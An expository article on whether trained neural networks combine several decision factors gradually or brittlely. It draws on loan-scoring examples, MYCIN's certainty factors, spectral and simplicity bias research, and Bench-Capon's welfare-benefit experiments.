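# Do trained neural networks find graded or brittle solutions to problems with many factors?

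## Graded and brittle ways of combining several factors

In a multi-factor problem, a decision depends on several factors at once, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another. For example, a lender weighs an applicant's income against their debts, and a doctor weighs a test result against the symptoms. A graded solution is a procedure whose output changes in proportion to changes in the relevant factors. A brittle solution works on familiar cases, but its output jumps or it fails after a modest change in the input. Neural networks learn their procedures from examples, so nobody decides in advance which kind of solution they will contain.

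A loan decision illustrates the difference. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who earns at least 30,000 a year and has a debt ratio (debts divided by yearly income) of at most 0.4, and to nobody else. Ana earns 29,900 and has a debt ratio of 0.02, while Ben earns 30,100 and has a debt ratio of 0.39. The bank turns Ana down and lends to Ben, even though he earns only 200 more and owes about twenty times as much.

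The bank could add the factors up instead. With weights invented for this example, the score is

s = 0.1 × (income in thousands − 30) − 10 × (debt ratio − 0.4)

and a logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that the bank treats as a chance of repayment. Ana's score is −0.01 + 3.8 = 3.79, which gives 0.98. Ben's is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, which gives 0.53. Another 100 of income would have turned Ana's rejection into an approval under the rule. Here it raises her estimate by about 0.0002.

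The bank still has to answer yes or no, so it needs a cutoff, say 0.5, and the decision again jumps from no to yes at that cutoff. But the jump now lies along a line where income and debt trade off. An extra 1,000 of income offsets an extra 0.01 of debt ratio, and someone who earns 25,000 gets the loan with a ratio of 0.35 or less. Applicants close to the line also have estimates close to 0.5, so a loan officer can see that the decision is close.

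In compensatory choice, such as the weighted sum, strength on one factor can offset weakness on another. In lexicographic choice, the most important factor decides and the others only break ties. A bank with one loan left that ranked applicants by income first would pick Ben over Ana, even if she earned 30,099 and owed nothing. The original rule is not lexicographic, since either factor alone can cause a rejection, but it doesn't allow compensation either. Depending on its weights, a weighted sum can also imitate lexicographic choice. If three yes-or-no factors have weights 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two combined.

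### How a neural network gets its weights

A neural network combines many such sums. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function, called the activation function. Common choices are the logistic curve and the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The loan score above is a network with a single unit. A network with more units can represent tradeoffs that vary with the inputs. For example, extra income could count for a lot among heavily indebted applicants and for little among the rest.

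The weights come out of an optimisation problem, as Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, sets out. The designer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples, and an algorithm looks for weights that make the loss small. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The algorithm moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction and repeats:

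new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The amount of extra income needed to offset a given debt, which no one writes into the program, depends on the training examples, the network's design and the loss function.

A common loss is squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, and it has a consequence that matters for multi-factor problems. Suppose the bank wants to predict what a borrower will cost it. Among borrowers with identical records, nine in ten cost 10 and one in ten costs 50. The network receives the same inputs for all of them and must give them all the same number, c. The average squared error is

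L(c) = 0.9 × (c − 10)² + 0.1 × (c − 50)²

Its slope is 2 × (c − 14), which is zero at c = 14. Starting from c = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves c to 2.8, then 5.04, then 6.83, closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 14 at every step.

The number 14 is the conditional mean, the average outcome given the inputs (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50). It is the right average for budgeting over a thousand such borrowers, but it is wrong for every individual borrower, by 4 for those who cost 10 and by 36 for the few who cost 50. The conditional mean is also graded, so if the share of expensive borrowers rises from a tenth to a fifth, the best prediction moves from 14 to 18. For a network that minimises the average absolute error instead, the best prediction stays at 10 until expensive borrowers make up half the group, then switches to 50. Some of the gradedness of trained networks therefore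 comes from the loss rather than the network's design. For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, coded as 1 or 0, the conditional mean is the probability of repayment.

### Smoothness

Rosca calls a function smooth if small changes in its input do not produce large changes in its output. The standard way to make this exact is the Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which

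‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K × ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v,

where the double bars measure distance. For a function with a gradient everywhere on a region without holes or dents, K equals the steepest slope, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain in a review of the subject. They also work out the constant for the logistic curve, 1/4, correcting a published value of 1. Applied to the loan score, this means that 100 of extra income, which moves s by 0.01, can never move the estimate by more than 0.0025. The two-threshold rule has no Lipschitz constant at all, because a single cent can carry an applicant from 0 to 1.

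When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the whole is at most the product of the constants of the parts. A network made of linear layers and ReLU or logistic units therefore always has a finite constant, but it can be large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each allow a total of up to 1,024. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), which applies the same measure to language models stored at very low numerical precision, describes this product as a loose upper bound, since the real constant may be far smaller. Even with a finite constant, a network's output can change almost as abruptly as a step function. If the loan weights are multiplied by 1,000, a person with a debt ratio of 0.4 who earns 29,900 gets an estimate of 0.00005, while a person with the same debt ratio who earns 30,100 gets 0.99995.

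A smooth function can also be wrong. Reversing the sign of the debt weight, so that debt counts in an applicant's favour, leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged but lowers Ana's estimate from 0.98 to 0.02. A function that gives every applicant 0.7 is smoother than either, with a constant of zero, but it ignores both factors. Rosca points out that too much smoothness in training leaves a model unable to fit the pattern in the data, while too little lets it fit accidents of the sample. Smoothness limits how much the output can respond. A good graded solution also has to respond to the right factors, in the right direction and by about the right amount.

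### The brittleness of expert systems

In earlier artificial intelligence research, "brittle" meant something broader than a jump at a threshold. In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers built rule-based systems, which are programs that decide by explicit conditions, usually written by people. The most ambitious were expert systems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, defined these as programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise, and warned of "unrealistic expectations" about them.

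MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It matched answers to questions about the patient against rules, each with a condition and an action, and recommended antibiotics. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. He nonetheless called such systems brittle, because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not detect when a case was beyond their limits.

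In McCarthy's example, MYCIN was told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, and it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died long before, because the urgent problem in cholera is the diarrhoea. MYCIN had no representation of death, or of illness as distinct from infection, so none of its rules could take the danger into account. When given the name of a bacterium discovered after the program was completed, MYCIN replied only "unrecognized response", which is a much less dangerous failure because the physician can see it.

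Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used "brittle" in much the same way, to describe large software that failed on problems its builders had not foreseen, and gave expert systems as an example. They thought such software needed a large base of real-world knowledge. McCarthy also wanted to express common sense in formal terms, and admitted that this had proved very difficult. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus thought the project hopeless. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), they argued that people learning a skill apply rules only as beginners, and that rules therefore could not capture everyday understanding. All of them attributed the failures to what the rules left out, and none of their criticisms depended on whether the rules gave sharp or gradual answers.

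### Rules that come in degrees

MYCIN's rules were graded. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the program's developers, reports that the physicians who supplied the rules kept using words such as "suggests", which plain if-then conditions could not express. The developers gave almost every rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that sets how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion.

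Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, works through a small case. A Mr Holmes hears from two neighbours that his burglar alarm is ringing. The call from the unreliable neighbour supports "alarm" with a factor of 0.5, the call from the more reliable one with 0.9. Two positive factors combine as

a + b − a × b = 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95

and the rule from "alarm" to "burglary", with a factor of 0.99, passes on 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94. Either call can partly stand in for the other, so the formula is compensatory. Where a rule requires two conditions together, however, the model takes the lower of their factors, and where either will do it takes the higher. In Heckerman's example of a heart-attack rule, evidence for chest pain stands at 0.7 and for shortness of breath at 0.9, and only the 0.7 counts. Stronger evidence of breathlessness would change nothing.

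Fuzzy logic lets vague words apply by degrees. Suppose "adequate income" rises evenly from 0 at 20,000 to 1 at 40,000, and "low debt" falls evenly from 1 at a ratio of 0.2 to 0 at 0.6. Ana's income is then adequate to degree 0.495 and her debt low to degree 1. Ben's figures are 0.505 and 0.525. If the bank requires both and takes the lower degree, as above, Ana gets 0.495 and Ben 0.505. The jump is gone, but Ana's near-total freedom from debt still doesn't raise her score. A hand-written rule can therefore be smooth without letting one factor offset another.

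MYCIN also shows how a graded system can acquire abrupt thresholds. Its developers had it disregard any condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less, mainly to stop it from asking pointless questions, and they describe this as a discontinuity. The cutoff interacted badly with an early formula for weighing supporting evidence against contrary evidence. Eight or nine supporting rules could raise belief in a diagnosis to 0.999, but one contrary rule at 0.8 then lowered it to 0.199. Because this was just under the cutoff, a single contrary rule could cancel any amount of support. In about 1977 the developers changed the formula so that the same evidence gave about 0.99.

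MYCIN's choice of treatment did not depend much on the exact values of its certainty factors. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded all the factors to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. With factors rounded to the nearest fifth, seven cases kept the same list of suspected organisms and all ten kept the same treatment. When only 0, 0.5 and 1 were allowed, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The developers attributed this stability partly to the fact that one drug covers many organisms. The test used only ten cases, all from the field the rules were written for, so it has no bearing on cases outside that field, such as McCarthy's cholera patient.

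Heckerman's main objection is that certainty factors can move belief smoothly in the wrong direction. If Mr Holmes hears on the radio about an earthquake, which can set off his alarm, he should believe more firmly that the alarm rang and less firmly that there was a burglary. But the rule from "alarm" to "burglary" raises his belief in a burglary too, because it works the same way whatever made the alarm more credible. Certainty factors can also count the same evidence more than once. Three news reports with certainty factors of 0.5 each combine to 0.875, even if all three journalists relied on the same telephone interview. An accurate set of rules would need a separate rule for every combination of observations, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no observation.

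Rules with certainty factors can be converted into a neural network. *Processes for Automated and Machine Assisted Knowledge Discovery* (Lacher, 2007) describes a method that turns each concept in an expert system into a unit and each certainty factor into a weight, with extra units for "and", "or" and "not". The resulting network gives the same answers as the original rules. Gradient descent on squared error can then tune the certainty factors from examples, so no expert has to guess them. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes networks as systems that satisfy many "soft numerical constraints" at once and can look, at a higher level, as if they follow hard rules. Rules and networks differ largely in where their numbers come from and how many they have.

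### Three claims about networks

People who expect networks to handle tradeoffs well may mean several different things. One old argument concerns damage. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique of network models of the mind, lists this argument among the attractions of the approach. When part of a brain is injured, performance usually declines gradually, whereas conventional computers are acutely sensitive to damage. But a network that tolerates damage could still give a bad answer to an unusual question. Claims about the answers themselves come in three strengths, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

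The most modest claim is that networks are graded within the range of their training data. If the bank has records of applicants who earn between 20,000 and 60,000, with debt ratios from 0 to 0.6, then a new applicant inside those limits should get an estimate close to those for similar applicants, and a slightly higher debt ratio should lower that estimate slightly. The training examples give the network direct evidence about such applicants, and the bank can test the claim by holding back some of its records from training.

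A bolder claim is that networks still give sensible outputs at extremes and under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The loan score shows how an estimate can go wrong at an extreme. An applicant who earns 1,000,000 and owes five times that amount scores 97 − 46 = 51, which the logistic curve turns into near-certain repayment. Such people may repay, but the bank's records contain no evidence either way, and the estimate merely continues a straight line. More flexible models have a further problem, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus described in 1992. A network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of examples do not fix them, so two networks may agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones. Rosca makes the milder claim that there are often many solutions with different properties outside the training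 data. Dreyfus and Dreyfus were guessing when they wrote "completely", and how much real networks differ on new cases is an empirical question.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrate distribution shift with a story they call a legend. An army trained a network to spot tanks among trees, and it succeeded even on photographs held back from training, but it failed on a new set. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Whether or not the story is true, it shows why the held-back photographs could not test whether the network had learned to recognize tanks. They came from the same two days as the training photographs, so the test needed photographs taken in other conditions.

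The boldest claim is that networks stay sensible even when something searches for their errors. A broker might submit an application to a bank in 10,000 slightly different versions, moving debts to a relative's name or counting a bonus as salary, and keep the version with the highest estimate. If the model badly overrates one version in 10,000, a bank that receives applications at random will hardly notice, but the broker will find that version nearly every time. A low average error rate therefore does not rule out large errors that a search would find. The search may be deliberate, as with adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. It may also be a by-product of optimisation, when a program looks for whatever gets the highest learned score, whether or not that score is correct. Luo and colleagues list vulnerability to adversarial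 attack separately from generalisation to unfamiliar data, though they connect both to a network's sensitivity to its inputs.

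## Why gradient descent learns smooth functions first

Many functions can fit the same loan records. Some fall steadily as debt rises, while others swing up and down between records. Gradient descent tends to fit the slowly varying part of a pattern before the rapidly varying part. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named this tendency spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019). Xu, Zhang and Xiao found it independently and called it the frequency principle.

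Almost any function is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, where a wave's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls across the range of the input. A rule that switches between two answers at regular intervals is a sum of waves with frequencies 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, whose heights are in the proportions 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. The high-frequency waves make the switches sharp, so a network that learns the low frequencies first will start with a gradual slope, even if the true rule has a threshold.

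### Experiments with sine waves

Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the waves roughly in order of frequency. In a second version, the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one and so contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error, but the network still learned the low frequencies first. Randomly changing the trained weights disrupted the high frequencies most. The researchers concluded that high frequencies need finely tuned weights, which make up a small part of the possible settings.

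They also added wave-shaped errors to the correct answers for images of handwritten digits. High-frequency errors hardly affected the network's best performance on held-back images, because it learned the true pattern before the errors. Low-frequency errors did more damage because the network learned them early. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, saw a similar sequence after changing half of the training labels at random. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. Spectral bias thus protects against erratic errors if training stops in time, but not against consistent ones, such as loan officers underrating everyone who is self-employed.

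Rahaman and colleagues attributed this learning order to the shape of the functions that ReLU networks compute. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so the whole function consists of flat pieces that meet at edges. They proved that, for a function with d inputs, the heights of the sine waves that make it up shrink with frequency k as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but may shrink only as 1/k² at right angles to an edge. With two inputs, doubling a high frequency divides the height by about eight in most directions, but perhaps only by four at right angles to an edge.

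The number of pieces and the network's Lipschitz constant limit the heights of the waves. A large Lipschitz constant requires large weights, and gradient descent increases the weights only gradually, so the network has to learn tall high-frequency waves late in training. The researchers confirmed that the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. But Basri and colleagues pointed out that this limit does not predict how long a particular wave will take to learn.

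### How errors shrink at different speeds

A more exact account starts from the side effects of each training step. When gradient descent adjusts the weights to correct the estimate for one applicant, the estimates for other applicants move too. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect:

K_ij = ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j)

Here ∇f(x_i) lists how much the estimate for applicant i would change if each weight grew slightly, and the dot multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Applicants with similar records usually have similar lists, so a correction for one carries over to the other. If e is the list of errors (estimate minus outcome) and η the learning rate, one step on half the summed squared error gives

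new e ≈ e − ηKe

K generally changes during training, but theorists have shown that it stays nearly fixed if the network is extremely wide and the learning rate η is extremely small, as Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*. The errors then split into separate patterns, the eigenvectors of K. After t steps, the fraction of the error remaining along pattern i is about exp(−ηλ_i t), where λ_i is the pattern's eigenvalue.

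An example with two borrowers shows why smooth patterns have large eigenvalues. Suppose their records are nearly identical, but one costs the bank 14 and the other 10. Let K be 0.505 for each borrower paired with themselves and 0.495 for the two paired with each other. If both estimates are too low by the same amount, the corrections reinforce each other, and λ = 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If one is too high and the other equally too low, the corrections nearly cancel, and λ = 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01.

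The network's estimates start at 0, and it has to learn an average of 12 and a deviation of 2 on either side. At ηt = 5, only exp(−5), or 0.7%, of the error in the average remains, compared with exp(−0.05), or 95%, of the error in the deviation, so the two estimates are 12.02 and 11.82. The network needs a hundred times as many steps to reach 13.99 and 10.01. Stopping early gives better estimates if the borrowers differed only by chance, but if they fall on opposite sides of a real threshold, both estimates will be wrong for most of training.

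For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are sine waves, and Basri and colleagues calculated that λ falls as 1/k². A wave of frequency k should therefore take about k² times as long to learn as a wave of frequency 1. They measured how long real networks took to fit waves of different frequencies to within 5%. The time grew as k^1.94 in both a shallow network and one with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 in one with ten, close to the predicted k².

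The square law shows how a network learns the threshold in the rule that switches between two answers. When 0.7% of the error at frequency 1 remains, 57% remains at frequency 3, 82% at frequency 5 and 94% at frequency 9. At that point the network's output rises and falls gently, and the edges sharpen only slowly afterwards.

The same researchers also found an exception. Most networks add a constant, called a bias term, to each unit's weighted sum. Without these constants, a shallow ReLU network could not learn a wave of frequency 3, although it could learn one of frequency 4. The order of learning follows the eigenvalues, which usually but not always favour low frequencies. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) analyses very deep networks and finds that training favours the main directions of variation in the data set, and that a suitable choice of input features makes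 the network learn a chosen higher frequency before the low ones.

Theorists have since calculated the delay for different network designs. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proved that two-layer ReLU networks learn each pattern at a speed that depends on its eigenvalue. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues of ReLU networks fall as a power of the frequency, while those of networks with perfectly smooth activation functions fall exponentially. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) studies a simple case in which n training steps learn frequencies up to about the fourth root of n, so doubling the frequency takes about 16 times as many steps.

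These delays matter in physics, where networks often have to reproduce fine detail. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026), which examines networks used in place of physical simulations, estimates that a tenfold increase in frequency requires roughly a hundred times as many training steps. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes spectral bias as helpful in some tasks but a hindrance in much of science and engineering.

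### Small weights and few bends

Another explanation looks at the size of the weights at the end of training. Consider a network with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and a separate straight-line term:

f(x) = c + sx + Σ a_r × ReLU(w_r x + b_r)

Each unit adds one bend, where the slope changes by |a_r w_r|. Suppose training adds a penalty of ½(a_r² + w_r²) for each unit and does not penalize c, s or b_r. Each unit's penalty is at least |a_r w_r|, and equals it when the two weights have the same size. The lowest possible penalty for a given function is therefore the sum of its slope changes. For a smooth curve, this sum becomes the total curvature, ∫|f″(x)| dx.

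Suppose the outcomes at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 3. Straight lines between the points have slopes of 1 and 2, so the slope changes by 1 and the penalty is 1. No function that fits the points can have a lower penalty, because its average slope has to rise from 1 between the first two points to 2 between the last two. A function that stays at 0 until x = 0.9, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then continues with a slope of 2 also fits all three points. But its slope changes by 10 and then by 8, so its penalty is 18. With more points, several functions may share the lowest penalty, and joining neighbouring points with straight lines always gives one of them.

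This gives a graded solution between known cases, since the estimate moves steadily from one to the next and never overshoots. However, the argument applies only if something keeps the weights small. A designer can add the penalty explicitly, but plain gradient descent doesn't include it. Rosca found that the finite step size in gradient descent can itself favour smoother functions, which suggests that training may have a similar effect without a penalty. Other activation functions favour other kinds of smoothness. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) reports that in 2025 Sahs, Pyle, Anselmi and Patel, assuming a fixed kernel, worked out which measure of roughness is penalised for a broad class of activation functions.

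Having few bends also differs from having low frequencies. Basri and colleagues trained a deep network on points with a gap in the data, and the network's output followed a slow wave across the gap. A more direct curve would also have looked fairly smooth, but it would have contained some high frequencies. If a bank has no records of applicants who earn between 30,000 and 40,000, the explanation based on bends and the one based on frequencies may therefore predict different estimates for those applicants.

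### Most weight settings give simple functions

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard and their co-authors attribute the preference to the network's design. A typical network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, so any method that finds weights to fit the data will probably find a simple function. This is one form of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions among all those that fit the data.

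*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that give a yes-or-no answer to seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10^38 such functions. The paper measures a function's complexity, K (not the kernel), by how short a compression algorithm can make its list of 128 answers. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so almost all functions are complex. But the probability that random weights produce a particular function falls at roughly the same exponential rate as K increases. These two effects nearly cancel, so a network with random weights has a realistic chance of computing a simple function.

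An experiment tested whether this preference causes good generalisation by varying the initial weights of networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve. Larger initial weights weaken the preference in these networks. Each network was trained to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested on the other 64. When the true function was simple, networks with a weaker preference made many more errors. When it was very complex, all the networks did badly. A method that picked at random among all the functions that fit did no better than chance. In the weakened networks, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to outweigh the enormous number of complex functions. Larger initial weights also led to worse results on handwritten digits and small photographs.

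A simple function need not be graded. The rule "approve if the first answer is yes" is about as simple as a rule can be, but it ignores the other six factors. The result helps explain why networks avoid needlessly irregular functions, but not why they would let factors offset one another. A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to discard useful factors.

It is also unclear how much gradient descent itself contributes to accuracy on new data. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, traced the conflict to the amount of training data. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1 and estimated the accuracy of a typical random set of weights that fits all the training images. With 30 training images of digits, typical weights for their basic network classified 28.5% of new images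 correctly, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all six combinations of network and data set. Gradient descent therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce, although 600 images and two-valued weights are far from modern practice.

### Tuning or removing the bias

A network's simplicity bias depends on its components. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured the complexity of the functions that many network designs compute with random weights. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. In networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose steeply with weight size and depth. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept functions simple, as did layer normalisation, which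 rescales a layer's signals to a standard size. Multiplying signals together, as transformers do in their attention layers, made functions more complex. Adding units to a layer did not affect complexity.

These results may seem to contradict the kernel calculation, in which smooth activation functions such as tanh favour low frequencies more strongly than ReLU does. The size of the weights probably explains much of the difference. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, tanh networks with small initial weights were about as biased towards simple functions as ReLU networks.

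Teney and colleagues used a task based on remainders to test whether the bias in untrained networks carries over to trained ones. Given several whole numbers, a network had to predict whether dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4 left a remainder of at most half the divisor. As the sum rises, the right answer alternates between yes and no, faster for smaller divisors. ReLU networks could fit the training examples for all three divisors but did well on new examples only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved the task for all three divisors after the researchers tuned the scale of the signals.

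The team built a network with no bias toward any frequency. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the team found it practically useless.

The designer can also change the bias by transforming the inputs. Tancik and colleagues replaced each input coordinate with a set of sine and cosine waves, and this raised the eigenvalues of high frequencies. In a test with 32 training points, strengthening the high-frequency inputs always lowered the training error. The error on new points was lowest at an intermediate strength and rose beyond it, as the network began to fit patterns specific to the training points.

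Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to search for the best activation function for each task. The algorithm repeatedly trained a small network from scratch, tested it on held-back data and adjusted the activation function's shape. For image classification the search helped little, and when it started from ReLU it arrived at a function close to GELU, a rounded version of ReLU already in wide use. However, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that the role of simplicity bias differs between types of image task.

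A weaker bias helped on other tasks. When networks predicted a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, those with new activation functions were more accurate, and their outputs varied more sharply between inputs. They also did better on data in tables, where a small change in one entry can change the right answer. When images contained two clues to the answer, the activation function affected which clue the network relied on. The largest gains were in arithmetic, where a single activation function trained on 22 tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. The researchers tested the method only on small networks.

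### What the theory leaves out

The kernel calculation assumes that K stays fixed, so training never changes which applicants the network treats as similar. In real networks, training does change this. A network might start by treating a baker and a builder with equal incomes as nearly the same, then learn that builders' earnings vary more over the year. Researchers call this feature learning. Basri and colleagues acknowledged doubts about whether calculations that leave it out apply to practical systems, though their predictions matched the small networks they tested. *Spectral methods* (2026), a review, still says the kernel explains spectral bias only in "certain situations". Mingard and colleagues say that research is at an early stage of understanding feature learning, and they expect feature learning to matter most on large data sets.

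The evidence for large transformers, the design behind current language models, is mostly indirect. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. The sequences were relatively simple, and changing the activation function made them simpler or more complex, much as in small networks. The test did not cover what such a model learns from text. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies noisy parity tasks, in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even, so changing any one of those inputs reverses it. It reports that, in other 2026 research, trained transformers preferred simple functions so strongly that researchers could construct noisy data sets from which the transformers failed to learn the right rule.

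Spectral bias describes the order of learning and also does not guarantee a smooth result after long training. In the kernel account, the error along every pattern with a positive eigenvalue eventually disappears, so the two borrowers' estimates end up at 14 and 10 whether or not the difference between them is meaningful. Longer training made the networks worse in the experiments with wrong labels, but it helps on some arithmetic tasks. There, a network fits its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time and then begins to answer them correctly, which is known as grokking. In tests by Teney and colleagues, suitable activation functions essentially removed this delay, and on one addition task the network learned about ten times as fast. They attribute grokking to a mismatch between the task and the functions that a standard network tends to learn.

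## Hand-written rules compared with learned weights

In most applications nobody knows exactly how the factors ought to combine, so nobody can check whether a network has learned to combine them correctly. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, avoided this difficulty by inventing a problem with a known answer. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a welfare benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant has to meet all six conditions:

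1. They have reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. They paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. They are married to the patient.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within 50 miles if the patient is an in-patient, and further away if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve facts determine each claim, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant numbers to see whether they would impair the networks' performance. One year's contributions can replace another's, but otherwise meeting one condition can't make up for failing another. For example, a 90-year-old claimant who is the patient's brother gets nothing, because his age can't make up for the wrong relationship. The correct solution is therefore a set of sharp conditions, and the experiment tests whether a network can find them.

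Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) on 2,400 claims, half of them valid. Each invalid claim failed one condition by design, and a program picked its other facts at random. On 2,000 new claims of the same kind, the networks were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

He then took claims that met every other condition and varied only the claimant's age and sex. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved people of almost any age. The network with three responded to age, but it approved people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. None of the three networks responded to the distance condition.

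The networks could score so well because most invalid claims failed several conditions at once. Suppose a network applies four of the six conditions and ignores the other two. Of 1,200 invalid claims, it rejects the 800 that were designed to fail one of those four. In Bench-Capon's rough calculation, each of the four conditions also rules out half of the remaining claims, so the other 400 shrink to 200, 100, 50 and finally 25. With 25 errors in 2,400 claims, the network is right almost 99% of the time.

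Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77% when each invalid claim failed exactly one condition. A network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would have scored 83% on a test set with equal numbers of valid and invalid claims, so these networks had learned less than that. *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis by Rijsbosch, repeated the experiment and tested all six conditions separately. The networks had learned none of them perfectly. Their accuracy was 84% to 88% on the marriage condition and about 50%, no better than guessing, on the distance condition.

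Bench-Capon also trained networks on claims that failed only one condition. The largest network never learned the task, but the other two reached about 98% on the harder test. They now approved women from about age 45 and men from about 50, which is 15 years too early but with the right gap between the sexes. Their scores on the original test barely changed, at 99.25% and 99.00%, so this test could not show which networks had learned the better rule.

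### More cases or better-chosen cases

Bench-Capon's networks were small and had little data. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training claims. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for one of their three network sizes; the other two gave similar results.

| Training claims | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age condition | Distance condition |
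|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The networks learned the age condition better from 2,400 well-chosen claims than from 50,000 ordinary ones. With 50,000 well-chosen claims, they also switched from refusal to approval at the right ages, 60 and 65. The networks could therefore represent the conditions, but fitting ordinary claims hardly required learning them. Constructing the better training set requires knowing the conditions, though, and anyone who knows them could just write the rule. Bench-Capon thought real claims might resemble the single-failure set, since people with no chance of a benefit seldom apply, but he did not find this argument conclusive.

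Rijsbosch tried other remedies while keeping the ordinary training claims. Wider networks reached at most about 80% on the single-failure test, removing all the irrelevant numbers raised accuracy to about 85%, and much more data brought it to about 90%. He based a second problem on simplified conditions for Dutch childcare benefit, because the tax authorities had used a self-learning model to look for fraud in that scheme and wrongly prosecuted thousands of families. His best network scored 98.6% on ordinary claims but only 63% on the condition about nationality and residence permits. A standard tool for explaining a network's outputs showed that the network used every relevant fact, which could have reassured someone who did not already know the conditions.

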